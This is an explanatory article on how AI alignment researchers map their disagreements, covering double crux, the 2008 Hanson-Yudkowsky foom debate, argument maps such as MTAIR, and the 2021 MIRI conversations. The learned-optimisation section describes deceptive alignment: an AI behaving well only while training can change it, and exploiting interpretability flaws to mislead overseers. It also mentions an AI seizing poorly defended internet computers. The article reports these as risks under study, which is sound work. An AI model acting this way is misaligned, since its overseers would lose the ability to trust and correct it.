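# Structured debates and maps of disagreement in AI alignment

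## What a crux is, and the first attempts to find one

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems, including future ones far more capable than people, do what their designers and users want. Its researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, how likely failure is to end in catastrophe, and which research would help. Since 2008, some of them have debated one another publicly in agreed formats or drawn diagrams of how claims depend on one another, hoping to find the few claims that a dispute depends on.

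A hypothetical case shows why people might think cruxes are worth finding. Two researchers each put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent. The first believes that nobody knows how to control a machine that outthinks its makers, and that if someone builds one, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Her overall estimate is 20 percent because she sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will build one this century. The second assumes that companies will build such machines, and he thinks the known safety methods work wherever people use them. His 20 percent is the chance that some company in a hurry skips them.

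These two people disagree about whether the machines will be built and whether the safety methods work, and they would spend a research budget on different things. A poll that asked only for their number would miss this, because they give the same one. They would also respond differently to new evidence. If both became certain that such machines will exist by 2035, her estimate would change to 80 percent and his would stay the same.

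The pollster's table is a *catalogue of views*, a term for anything that sets positions side by side without making their holders answer one another. Surveys, newsletters and literature reviews are all examples. A longer questionnaire with questions about their reasons would have distinguished the two researchers. But it might not have shown which reasons their conclusions depended on, because people often list reasons they could give up without changing their conclusion.

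A *crux* is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the question in dispute. Whether anyone will build the machine is a crux for the first researcher's estimate. The second researcher has no doubt about that, and his estimate depends on whether companies will take care. A *double crux* is a claim that is a crux for both parties to a disagreement, and the term also refers to a conversation method for finding one.

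There are several other ways to look for a crux. In a *structured debate*, people who disagree argue under an agreed format, with a moderator, a written record or a set task. An *argument map* is a diagram whose nodes are claims and whose links show which claims bear on which others, so a reader can trace the first researcher's 20 percent back to the two guesses that produced it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, a practice that AI researchers borrowed from other sciences, opponents work on a joint project and agree in advance on questions or tests that should separate their views. The *ideological Turing test* checks whether someone understands an opponent's view. That person states the view, and the people who hold it judge whether they would accept the statement as their own. Someone who fails may have been arguing against a position that nobody holds. The test is named after Alan Turing's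 proposal to test a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's.

Finding cruxes should matter most for a *research agenda*, which is a programme of work plus the assumptions about AI that make it worth doing. If one of those assumptions is a crux and proves false, there is no longer a reason to do the work.

### The double-crux method

Duncan Sabien (2017) publicly explained the method in *Double crux* on behalf of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops. According to CFAR, people who disagree usually repeat their conclusions more loudly, decide that the other person is stupid or biased, or agree to disagree, which keeps the peace but leaves the question unresolved.

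Under the method, the pair stop arguing about the disputed claim, A, and look together for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. The person who believes A must be ready to give it up if B proves false, and the person who rejects A must be ready to accept it if B proves true. One of them will then have to change sides on A whether B proves true or false. This is why CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled it. The two people now agree on what evidence would matter and can look for it together.

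The post uses school uniforms as its example. One person thinks middle-school pupils should wear them, and the other disagrees. The written procedure has five steps, and this example can illustrate all of them.

The first step is to find the disagreement. One person may accept a claim that the other rejects, or they may differ in confidence, as when one gives a claim 60 percent and the other 90. The second step is to make the disagreement precise. The pair define their terms, choose a specific test case, and, where they can, discuss what someone should do, which is easier to settle than what is better in general. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is too loose because it doesn't name something a person could in principle observe or count.

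In the third step, each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then the two compare lists. It helps to ask what would make you stop believing the claim. Suppose the supporter writes that uniforms reduce class distinctions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The opponent thinks this is wishful, so the two have a candidate for B.

In the fourth step, which CFAR calls resonating, they check the candidate by imagining that it turned out true, then false, and noticing any reluctance to change their minds. The supporter may have said that uniforms would halve bullying, then notice that she believes only a weaker claim about open bullying. Or the opponent may find that he would object to uniforms even if they did blur class lines, perhaps because he thinks schools should not choose anyone's clothes. In that case B is not his crux, and the pair should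 look for another. The fifth step is to repeat the process, moving from B to a C and then a D, until they reach a claim that they can research or test.

The method is demanding because each person has to think they might be the one who is wrong, assume the other is acting in good faith, believe that the question has an answer, and want to know it. CFAR also admits that the search in the third step is the part it teaches worst. A later version for the organisation's handbook, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative".

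Gregory Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, thought that users of the method were looking for something that seldom exists. On most hard questions, a reasonable person's confidence rests on many considerations, some for and some against, and no single one decides the conclusion. Someone who doubts that God exists may think the existence of evil is the best argument for doubting, but if persuaded that the argument fails, they will probably go on doubting for their other reasons. A crux that two opponents share must be rarer still. Lewis also noted that the strict definition of a crux limits how confident someone can be. If the supporter of uniforms would abandon them on learning that they do nothing about class, she cannot be more confident in uniforms than in the claim about class. If she is 90 percent confident in the first and 60 percent in the second, either she has contradicted herself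 or she has mistaken a strong consideration for a crux. Lewis expected the second error to be common. He preferred a method he had seen good philosophers use, in which each side names the considerations that most affect its view. The two sides rank these by how much changing one's mind about each would shift one's confidence, then work down the list, leaving each item when discussing it is no longer productive. Where double crux did seem to help, he credited the open-mindedness it requires at the outset.

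CFAR had anticipated part of this. If neither person has a single crux, and each has something like eight partial ones, any five of which would be enough to change their mind, CFAR advises them to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. People who teach the method have a better reply, which is that many reasons can depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. A person may have many grounds for believing that a dropped stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics. If they learn that they are standing on the Moon, all of those grounds become irrelevant, though none has been shown to be false. On this view, two people can trade considerations for hours because they are relying on different unstated assumptions.

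Both pictures are plausible, and someone with a dozen arguments about AI risk could fit either. There is little evidence that double crux works better than any other patient conversation, and it consists mostly of reports from people who teach the method or attended the workshops. However, two people left a long written record of trying to find the source of their disagreement about AI, some years before the method was publicly written up.

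### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, consists mostly of their posts and their comments on each other's posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published it. Hanson and Yudkowsky called the sudden rise "foom". Researchers now discuss the question as *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from modest effects on the world to decisive ones.

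On 18 November Hanson listed seven points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. A survey could have found that gap more easily than the explanation Hanson offered in the same post, which was that the two relied on different sorts of abstraction and trusted their own private analysis to different degrees.

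Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback. He argued that, until now, whatever was doing the improving had itself stayed roughly the same. Natural selection improved brains, but better brains did not make natural selection work faster. Human brains then produced science and technology while remaining much as they were. An AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would create a feedback loop, because each improvement would make it better at improving itself. He illustrated the effect of feedback with a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, her returns add up in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If she buys more bonds with it, her total grows exponentially, *dy*/*dt* = *my*, because the rate of growth depends on how much she already has. Technical progress was already roughly exponential with unchanging human brains behind it, so he expected something faster from an AI that could improve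 itself.

He did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, so his prediction was qualitative. He argued that a process that feeds on itself tends either to die out or to run away, as a nuclear chain reaction does depending on whether each neutron produces slightly fewer or slightly more than one further neutron. Progress would be steady and slow enough for humans to follow only if the returns on improvement diminished at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they should. He had supporting arguments, not all of which needed to be true. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggested to him that evolution had not run into sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. An AI might also take over the many poorly defended computers on the internet and multiply its resources overnight. He expected the period of fastest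 growth to last weeks or hours.

That argument explains why progress would be fast, but not why a single system would win. For that, he argued that AI programs built on different designs could not share learned concepts, which he wrote anyone could confirm by looking at the field at the time. Each system learned separately from raw data, so he expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them and compound there.

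Hanson accepted that change could be fast. He counted a few times when growth had jumped to a much faster rate, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and thought another jump was perhaps due, after which the world economy might double every week to month. But he objected to the idea that all this could happen inside one project. He had opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself and emerge strong enough to take over the world. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the improvement of computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite about as good a head start as anyone could want, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.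 Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson expected the same of AI. A system has an architecture, which is its overall design, and content, which is the many small separable things it knows. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards and sell content to one another, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single firm getting far ahead. Yudkowsky could avoid that conclusion only if very powerful architectural insights came in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He also found the feedback equations unpersuasive, because in a real economy dozens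 of factors speed one another up and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could state the other's position to the other's satisfaction. In the terms of the ideological Turing test, both failed, though to their credit they noticed. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument in three paragraphs and asked whether this was close enough to deserve a reply. Yudkowsky answered with a different argument, in terms of curves fitted to the history of optimisation, and apologised for writing it in a rush. He later said that Hanson's summary covered just one of the paths he had in mind. When Yudkowsky described Hanson's scenario, he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. After he tried again, Hanson corrected him on the doubling time and on whether Hanson had considered minds that run faster than ours.

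Hanson and Yudkowsky kept returning to abstractions, by which both meant decisions about which details to ignore and which things to treat as alike. Hanson took his from growth economics, where, he said, hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing models against data and against one another. Yudkowsky had worked out many of his own, about "optimisation" and its feedback loops. He complained that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading nearly settles the argument before it begins.

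On 3 December Hanson turned his preference into a rule. He wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on nearby matters where data are plentiful, and apply only the theories that hold up there to distant matters. Yudkowsky asked how an observer limited to ideas tested before humans existed could have foreseen what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have done a decent job. That is a real weakness in the rule if the arrival of AI resembles the arrival of humans, but he and Yudkowsky were still arguing about whether it does.

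The next day Yudkowsky pointed out that past data can fit several abstractions that may lead to different predictions about the future. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, could be a fact about the passing of time, rising investment, or the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the historical curve, but only the third leads you to expect a sharp change when fast computers start doing the research. He then applied Hanson's own standard to a paper Hanson had written on growth with machine workers. As Yudkowsky read it, nothing in the paper allowed for workers that think faster than humans, and he asked what made its model "vetted". Hanson replied that it used one of the simplest standard models in the field, and that finding an untested abstraction convenient does not make it trustworthy.

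So the two had found a deeper disagreement, about when a person may trust an untested abstraction. It was not quite a double crux. Yudkowsky came close to treating it as a crux for himself, writing that he would have little left to talk about if Hanson threw out every possibility that experience had not vetted. But Hanson said he had also given detailed reasons against Yudkowsky's growth model that did not depend on vetting, and he might well have stayed below 1 percent even if he had relaxed his rule. Yudkowsky suspected that the rule was not the real issue.

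Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to identifying a better candidate. In a post meant to wrap up the debate, Hanson wrote that everything seemed to come down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find architectural insights. Yudkowsky replied on 8 December that he had spent a walk the day before asking how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. These are nearly the same question, and it looks like a crux for both. The main reason to expect a lone project to pull ahead disappears if AI progress is mostly an accumulation of small details, while Hanson's reason for expecting competitors to keep up disappears if a few deep ideas account for most of it. The question is also more about fact than method, so later experience could help answer it. Hanson asked what evidence there was for a dense run of such insights. But Yudkowsky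 attributed the disagreement instead to Hanson's habit of modelling future minds as sealed boxes that behave like people and merely cost less.

Yudkowsky and Hanson considered bringing in a judge. Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller, who had contributed a guest post, and Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth. Jones had already read and liked Hanson's paper. Yudkowsky had doubts about any such judge, because growth economists had studied only humans and he did not expect their standards to apply to anything else. Choosing a judge therefore depended on the question the judge was supposed to settle.

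By then Yudkowsky felt burned by the conversation, as he said Hanson did, and he doubted that they would finish it. The two debated the same themes live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community writes. In 2021, Yudkowsky debated related questions with other researchers.

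In the strict sense, a crux is a claim that would overturn someone's conclusion if it turned out to be false. Readers can judge the 2008 debate, and the more elaborate attempts that followed it, by whether they found a crux, whether anyone changed their mind, and whether anyone changed their work.

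## Argument maps, from the 2019 diagram to Modeling Transformative AI Risk

Hanson and Yudkowsky spread their arguments over dozens of blog posts, and readers had to work out for themselves which claims supported which conclusions. An argument map shows these connections. An early example for AI, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), traced ways a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. Its structure came from the published literature, and it was meant to show the main uncertainties and the early events to watch for. In 2019, two researchers mapped what people in the field disagreed about.

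### The Cottier-Shah diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) diagrammed hypotheses they thought were important and controversial, to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They included only ideas connected with AI systems that work against the people around them, and left out premises that few people in AI safety disputed, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

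Some boxes in the diagram hold hypotheses, phrased as questions, and others hold arguments, scenarios and research approaches. An arrow leaving a hypothesis can be labeled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", sometimes with a reason beside it. "Defer" suits someone who thinks the question is too unclear to answer yet. An arrow means that an answer counts for or against whatever the arrow points to, not that anything follows logically. Cottier and Shah warned readers to check whether they accepted the reason beside an arrow before following it.

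One path begins at the box *Agentive AGI?*, the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. AGI here means a system at least as good as any human at almost every economically relevant mental task. The main alternative was "comprehensive AI services", in which superhuman ability comes from a large collection of specialised systems. Someone who expects an agent has a reason to answer yes to *Inconspicuous failure?*, the question of whether people would find a catastrophic failure overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. A goal-directed system might find a way around each safeguard, and might have an incentive to deceive its overseers. That answer supports aiming for near proof-level assurance, where developers are almost as sure of a system's alignment as a mathematician is of a theorem. Cottier and Shah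 associated this view mostly with MIRI. Someone who expects a collection of services has more reason to hope that people will notice mistakes and correct them along the way.

Which research looks worthwhile also depends on the box *ML scales to AGI?*, which covers whether today's machine learning (ML) methods can reach human level without fundamental changes. If they can, safety work on current systems is more likely to apply to the dangerous ones. People who doubt that they can, or who think alignment requires deep insights whatever the methods turn out to be, may choose foundational research, which tries to work out what intelligence and agency are. Two researchers arguing about whether foundational work deserves funding could follow the arrows backwards and discover that their underlying disagreement is about whether today's methods can reach human level.

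Drawing the map also exposed an ambiguity in the argument over takeoff. Cottier and Shah gave separate boxes to a sudden jump *to* AGI and a sudden jump *from* AGI, and thanked the researcher Ben Garfinkel for pointing out that the difference matters. They thought a jump to AGI would most likely come from a new insight, a new architecture or a large increase in computing resources, and a jump from AGI from a system improving itself. They wrote that published work had not clearly distinguished the two, so people who rejected "a discontinuity" might have been rejecting different things. They also believed that support for some kind of discontinuity had fallen considerably over the previous few years, but could not tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined.

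Readers soon found limits in the diagram. One asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to a scenario in which AI systems outcompete humans economically, and suggested pointing it elsewhere. The reply was that, after a few months, the original reason was no longer certain, and that the suggested link was not strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Another reader pointed out that the diagram covered accidents but left out both misuse and non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. It therefore omitted the crux for the hypothetical researcher whose 20 percent depended on some company skipping the known safety methods.

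### Modeling Transformative AI Risk

Cottier then joined the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), a larger attempt to extend the diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute led it with David Manheim and with Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory paid for the first year, and most of the team later continued with support from a charitable fund. Manheim (2021) gathered the project's eight posts into a sequence, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and the team described the whole project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The team built its map from a literature review, its members' own understanding and comments from outside researchers.

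The map consists of nodes, which represent hypotheses and other uncertain quantities, and *modules*, which are boxes that open to show maps of their own. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change your estimate of the second. The first need not cause the second, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but doesn't cause it. The arrows never form a loop, so a calculation can run from the inputs to the end.

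The input modules cover progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI methods, and competition between developers. These affect when and how people will build *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the project's term for machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost every economically relevant information-processing task that humans do. The team avoided "AGI" because some people think the term carries assumptions about what intelligence is. Other modules cover the different routes to HLMI, including today's deep learning and human brain emulation, and how fast capabilities would grow afterwards. One module covers learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with a goal of its own, and others cover the effect of safety research. The final outputs are the probabilities of two kinds of disaster. In one, a misaligned system or coalition gains a decisive advantage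 over everyone else. In the other, humanity gradually loses control without anyone seizing it.

Much of the 2008 debate reappears in a module called *Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence*, which draws on human evolution, the human brain, human culture, machine learning and the longer history of AI. It includes Yudkowsky's arguments about evolution and Hanson's argument that if machine learning advanced by leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of citations. These analogies and arguments contribute to an estimate of how hard it would be to make a human-level machine somewhat more intelligent.

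The team used a naive Bayes classifier here, which separates how sure a person is of a fact from how much they think it matters. Suppose a reader is undecided, at 50 percent, about whether such improvements would be easy. She thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, is twice as likely to have a uniform design if improvements are easy than if they are hard. If neuroscientists convince her that the design is uniform, she moves to 67 percent. Another reader, who thinks brains are no evidence about machines, accepts the same neuroscience and stays at 50. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks about how far to trust analogies, and with this method each could have written down a number for it. The method is called naive because it treats each piece of evidence as independent. Arguments from the brain and from evolution probably overlap, so a reader who counts both in full will end up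 too confident.

### One module, node by node

The module on learned optimisation shows how detailed the map became. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) illustrates the risk with a program trained to find its way out of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The program may learn to search very efficiently for the next red door. This works in training, but in a maze with a differently coloured exit, the program will skilfully search for red doors instead of the exit. A learned program that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the training process that produced it is the *base optimiser*.

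The module outputs the probability that HLMI fails in this way, which requires four things to happen: the system contains a mesa-optimiser; the mesa-optimiser behaves well in training but has an objective that diverges from the intended one outside training; the mismatch is bad enough to be unsafe; and nobody stops the system from being deployed. The overall probability is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier things have happened. With invented values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is about 0.11.

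Whether the system contains a mesa-optimiser depends first on whether a training process produces the system, as in deep learning but not in copying a human brain. The second consideration is a general argument with three parts. A program that can search for solutions may generalise better than one made of many narrow, highly tuned routines. Training on a broad task, such as predicting the next word in any text, would favour programs that generalise. The architecture and training method may make such programs easier or harder to find. The last node contains analogies to natural selection, which produced humans who pursue goals other than reproduction, and to economies, which produce firms. Cottier also listed evidence from the machine learning of the time and noted that researchers disputed what it showed. It was unclear whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a mesa-optimiser.

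The module has only two nodes on the mismatch between objectives, because Cottier had found little debate about it. Many more objectives fit the training data than fit the developers' real intention. One node contains the same sort of analogies as before. The other concerns whether the program has internalized the objective itself or has a model of what its trainers want and acts on that. Cottier compared the program to an employee on a trial period, who may work hard because he enjoys it or because he has figured out what the company wants to see.

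Three nodes concern whether the mismatch is dangerous. The first is whether a program willing to accept correction tends to become more willing, which would make small errors shrink over time. The second is whether accidental objectives are harmless oddities. The third is deception. A program might behave well only while its trainers can still change it, just as someone who wants only a salary will work hard until the company hires him and then do as little as he can.

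Cottier divided deception into smaller questions. Almost any objective gives a program a reason to fake good behaviour, while a program defers honestly only if its objective points at exactly the right thing, so there are more ways to end up with a deceptive program. But a program has no reason to deceive unless it cares about what happens after the current round of training. It also has to understand that it is in training and protect its objective while training continues to alter it. Cottier thought the answer might depend on how training works in modern neural networks, which experiments could in principle uncover.

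The final condition holds if the developers fail to notice the danger or fail to agree to stop. In the model, research into interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is doing from its internals, reduces the risk because it should make the danger easier to notice. Cottier allowed that it could also increase the risk, because a deceptive program might exploit flaws in the tools and leave its overseers more confident than before.

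A reader who thinks the worry is exaggerated can use this module to find which step they reject. One reader may expect HLMI to consist of many narrow routines, while another may accept every step except that developers would go ahead. These readers have different cruxes, so different experiments would change their minds.

### How numbers isolate a crux

A reader can do all of that without numbers, but numbers would also show how much of a disagreement each claim accounts for. In an example with invented figures, two readers agree that the risk of catastrophe is 0.30 if claim A is true and 0.05 if it is false, but one gives A a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8.

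| | Probability of A | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader one | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reader two | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.25 |

The two readers' risk estimates differ by 0.15 only because they disagree about A. Their probabilities for A differ by 0.6, and the risk differs by 0.25 depending on whether A is true, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If both learned whether A was true, they would agree on the risk.

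The same arithmetic can show that a crux is false. These readers might argue more fiercely about another claim, B, which one gives a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. If both think B would raise the risk only from 0.14 to 0.16, their disagreement about B accounts for just 0.016 of the difference between their risk estimates, and they could drop it.

Settling a claim can also widen a disagreement. Suppose another pair both give A a probability of 0.5 and agree that the risk is 0.05 if A is false. If A is true, one puts the risk at 0.30 and the other at 0.10, so their overall estimates are 0.175 and 0.075. Proof that A is false would end their disagreement, but proof that it is true would double the gap from 0.10 to 0.20. They should discuss what would happen if A were true, and research into whether it is true might not help them agree.

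Lewis preferred ranking considerations to searching for strict cruxes, and a map with numbers in it also lets readers calculate that ranking. Forecasters later turned a similar idea into a measure of how good a crux is.

### The planned quantitative model

The MTAIR team planned to fill its map with expert estimates, which users could replace with their own. The software would draw random values from the experts' ranges, calculate the outcome, and repeat this many times to produce a spread of results. A finished model might estimate the chance of HLMI by a given year, or show how the value of a research strategy changes if hardware improves faster than expected. When the team introduced the project in August 2021, this work was still mostly at the planning stage.

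In the eighth post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Manheim (2021) reported that the team had so far tested its methods for questioning experts only on its own members. The 2022 report described a framework for a quantitative model, with an initial software implementation that could take probability estimates, but the team had not yet collected those estimates from experts.

Manheim said the delay arose because the team could not ask for numbers until it knew how the experts would interpret the questions. If respondents disagree about what HLMI is, or think the idea is confused, their dates for its arrival can't be compared. Researchers also used "mesa-optimiser" in different ways. People who had never worried about the problem would struggle to answer a question about it, which would bias the results towards those who had.

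The team therefore started with *pile sorting*, a method from anthropology and sociology. An interviewer gives an expert cards labelled with AI safety terms and asks the expert to arrange them in groups that make sense. The expert explains the choices aloud, and can add cards or put copies of one in several groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. Comparing the results should show which experts organise the subject differently before anyone asks them for a probability. The team had not worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion.

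Manheim called long-term forecasts on this subject extremely unreliable, but he thought that people who make decisions about AI already use implicit probabilities and might as well write them down. He acknowledged that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any estimates, and that the pile sorting might teach the team little.

Expert estimates have been easier to build into narrower models. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* sets out a method that divides cyber risk into specific attack scenarios. For each one, it models how often someone begins the attack, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do, and it relies on experts to judge how much AI helps. Cybersecurity specialists know what these quantities mean, which gives them a large advantage over people estimating whether a future machine will contain a mesa-optimiser. It is still unclear whether combining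 estimates of the parts gives a better answer than asking the same specialists to estimate the total risk.

### What a map leaves out

Even if every number were filled in, the people supplying them would be answering questions worded by someone else. Cottier based the learned optimisation module mostly on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". He had read responses from people who disagreed, but the model did not explicitly represent their views. If a critic enters a low probability because they think "mesa-optimiser" is a poor way to describe neural networks, the result will look the same as that of someone who accepts the concept but expects mesa-optimisers to be rare.

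Wording also caused trouble between people who broadly agreed. One node in the analogies module was the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". A reader asked whether this meant current methods or whatever methods HLMI would use. Someone who expected one more great insight before HLMI would call current methods a dead end and still predict a fast takeoff. On the map, their doubt about current methods would have counted as evidence against a fast takeoff. The team mostly accepted the point and said that its posts on routes to HLMI and on takeoff would discuss it further. The ambiguity came to light only when someone had to label a node, which is an argument for drawing maps. But it also shows how easily a respondent's number could mean the opposite of what they intended.

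Size is a more practical difficulty. Cottier and Shah kept their diagram readable by leaving out weaker links. MTAIR kept more of them but hid them inside nested modules, so readers had to open one module after another and remember what each contained. Nodes that mattered in several places appeared as copies, and the software sometimes drew a two-headed arrow between modules when the influence ran only one way. Editing the full model required an expensive licence for the program, Analytica. Better software could ease these problems, but it could not remove the trade-off between completeness and readability, because a map that includes every consideration a careful person has in mind will be about as hard to take in as the literature it replaces.

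Disagreements about how to reason are the hardest to map, and the team met one in the dispute over MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent designs", which sought a mathematical understanding of how an ideal reasoner would work. One possible crux was how far rationality has precise laws. But the team found that people disagreed about what the debate was about. It described three possible versions of the core dispute and asked for comments, but the discussion reached no consensus. So the team used a simpler substitute in the map, with nodes for whether such designs are possible, how difficult they are and whether researchers would finish in time.

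The team planned to handle part of this by adding "meta-uncertainties", such as the general unreliability of long-term forecasts, which would reduce confidence in everything the model produced. Hanson could have used such a setting to express his distrust of untested abstractions. It would not have captured his view that tested abstractions from growth economics deserved much more trust, because that view affects which nodes belong on the map. Researchers who model AI risk still face this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested. When two people reject each other's structure, each needs a separate map, and there may be no node at which to compare their numbers.

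The map did prompt at least one researcher, who studied how to align AI modelled on the human brain, to set out the assumptions behind his work. He was replying to Cottier's request that readers name the cruxes for any research agenda they knew. He said his work was mainly useful if human intelligence runs on learning algorithms that people can understand, and if someone reproduces those algorithms before anyone builds HLMI another way. But he doubted that his probabilities for these claims mattered much to the decision to work on this kind of AI. He thought the field should prepare for several kinds at once, and that few people were preparing for this one.

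### Maps made with language models

Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to remove the manual work of building these models. The project, AMTAIR, uses a language model to extract an argument map from a written text. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer estimated that building one formal model by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. He added that such a model started to go out of date as soon as it was finished, and that comparing several worldviews required several models.

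AMTAIR works in two stages. The language model first turns a text into an indented outline, in which each claim has the claims that influence it listed beneath. It then adds probabilities, taken from the text where the author gives them. The outcome is a *Bayesian network*, a map in which each claim has a table of probabilities that depends only on the claims with arrows pointing into it. For claims *X*₁ to *Xₙ*, the probability of any complete combination of answers is the product of the entries in those tables:

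P(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*Xₙ* | parents of *Xₙ*)

A claim's "parents" are the claims with arrows pointing to it. This keeps the work manageable because nobody has to assign a probability to every combination directly.

Meyer's main test case was an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and gave each a probability. Two helpers mapped Carlsmith's paper and one other by hand. Meyer reported that their maps resembled the software's in structure, while the probabilities varied as he had expected. The comparison tested, on two papers, whether the software maps an argument roughly as a person does. In a stricter test, similar to the ideological Turing test, the author of the argument would decide whether the map represents it fairly.

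Some of the numbers in Meyer's chapter are inconsistent. He lists Carlsmith's six probabilities as 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65 and gives the combined risk as about 0.05, but they multiply to 0.064. In a separate example of the file format, he enters 0.05 as the probability of an existential catastrophe. He also enters a 0.20 probability that humanity loses control, a 0.95 probability of catastrophe if it does, and a 0.001 probability if it does not, which together imply an overall probability of about 0.19. The example is only an illustration, but a program could have caught the contradiction. Meyer also credits MTAIR with collecting probabilities through structured interviews with experts, which does not fit Manheim's statement that the team had not yet used its methods with outsiders.

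Websites about AI cruxes have taken automation further, with less sign of anyone checking the results. The EA Crux Project's *Intervention Effectiveness Matrix* compares ways of reducing AI risk and attaches quality scores out of 100 to some of the topics it links to. Its description of AI governance is just a leftover note saying that the page on that topic has no actual content. The Longterm Wiki sorts people in AI safety into four groups by worldview, from "doomer" to "technical optimist". It also claims that a mismatch between what people believe and what they work on may waste 20 to 50 percent of the field's resources. Supporting that figure would require finding out what researchers believe and how much their work would be worth if they were wrong, and the second is close to the question the whole field is arguing about.

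A similar diagram links the factors that shape humanity's long-term future. Its maker called it an early draft and said that the language model Claude had generated most of the lines between the nodes. Cottier and Shah, by contrast, could try to defend the lines in their diagram when a reader asked.

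## The 2021 MIRI conversations on how hard alignment is

Thirteen years after debating Hanson, Yudkowsky again tried to find the source of a disagreement by arguing on the record. He now thought people would very probably fail to align the first AGI, but many researchers who took the danger seriously were more hopeful. In September 2021 MIRI opened several channels on the chat service Discord where he could argue with them. The conversations MIRI lists took place between early September and late November. Yudkowsky argued about alignment itself mainly with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and at the end with Rohin Shah, who had drawn the 2019 diagram with Cottier. His exchange with Paul Christiano was mostly about takeoff speed.

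### How the conversations worked

Ngo and Yudkowsky typed to each other in blocks of about 90 minutes while other researchers watched and sometimes commented. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, keeping time, proposing cruxes and asking for paraphrases. Between sessions, Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. MIRI published the logs almost unedited, only fixing typos, reordering some messages and removing the names of people who did not want to appear. The series came to nearly 200,000 words and ended in March 2022 with an open question session on LessWrong.

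Ngo's summaries of Yudkowsky's views served as repeated ideological Turing tests. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that he was describing the current course, which people could still change. When Ngo called consequentialism "the" core concept that people had trouble grasping, Yudkowsky changed it to "a" concept. Yudkowsky said he talked about whatever the other person was stuck on, so his emphasis was a poor guide to the basis for his view. He asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by naming his main argument.

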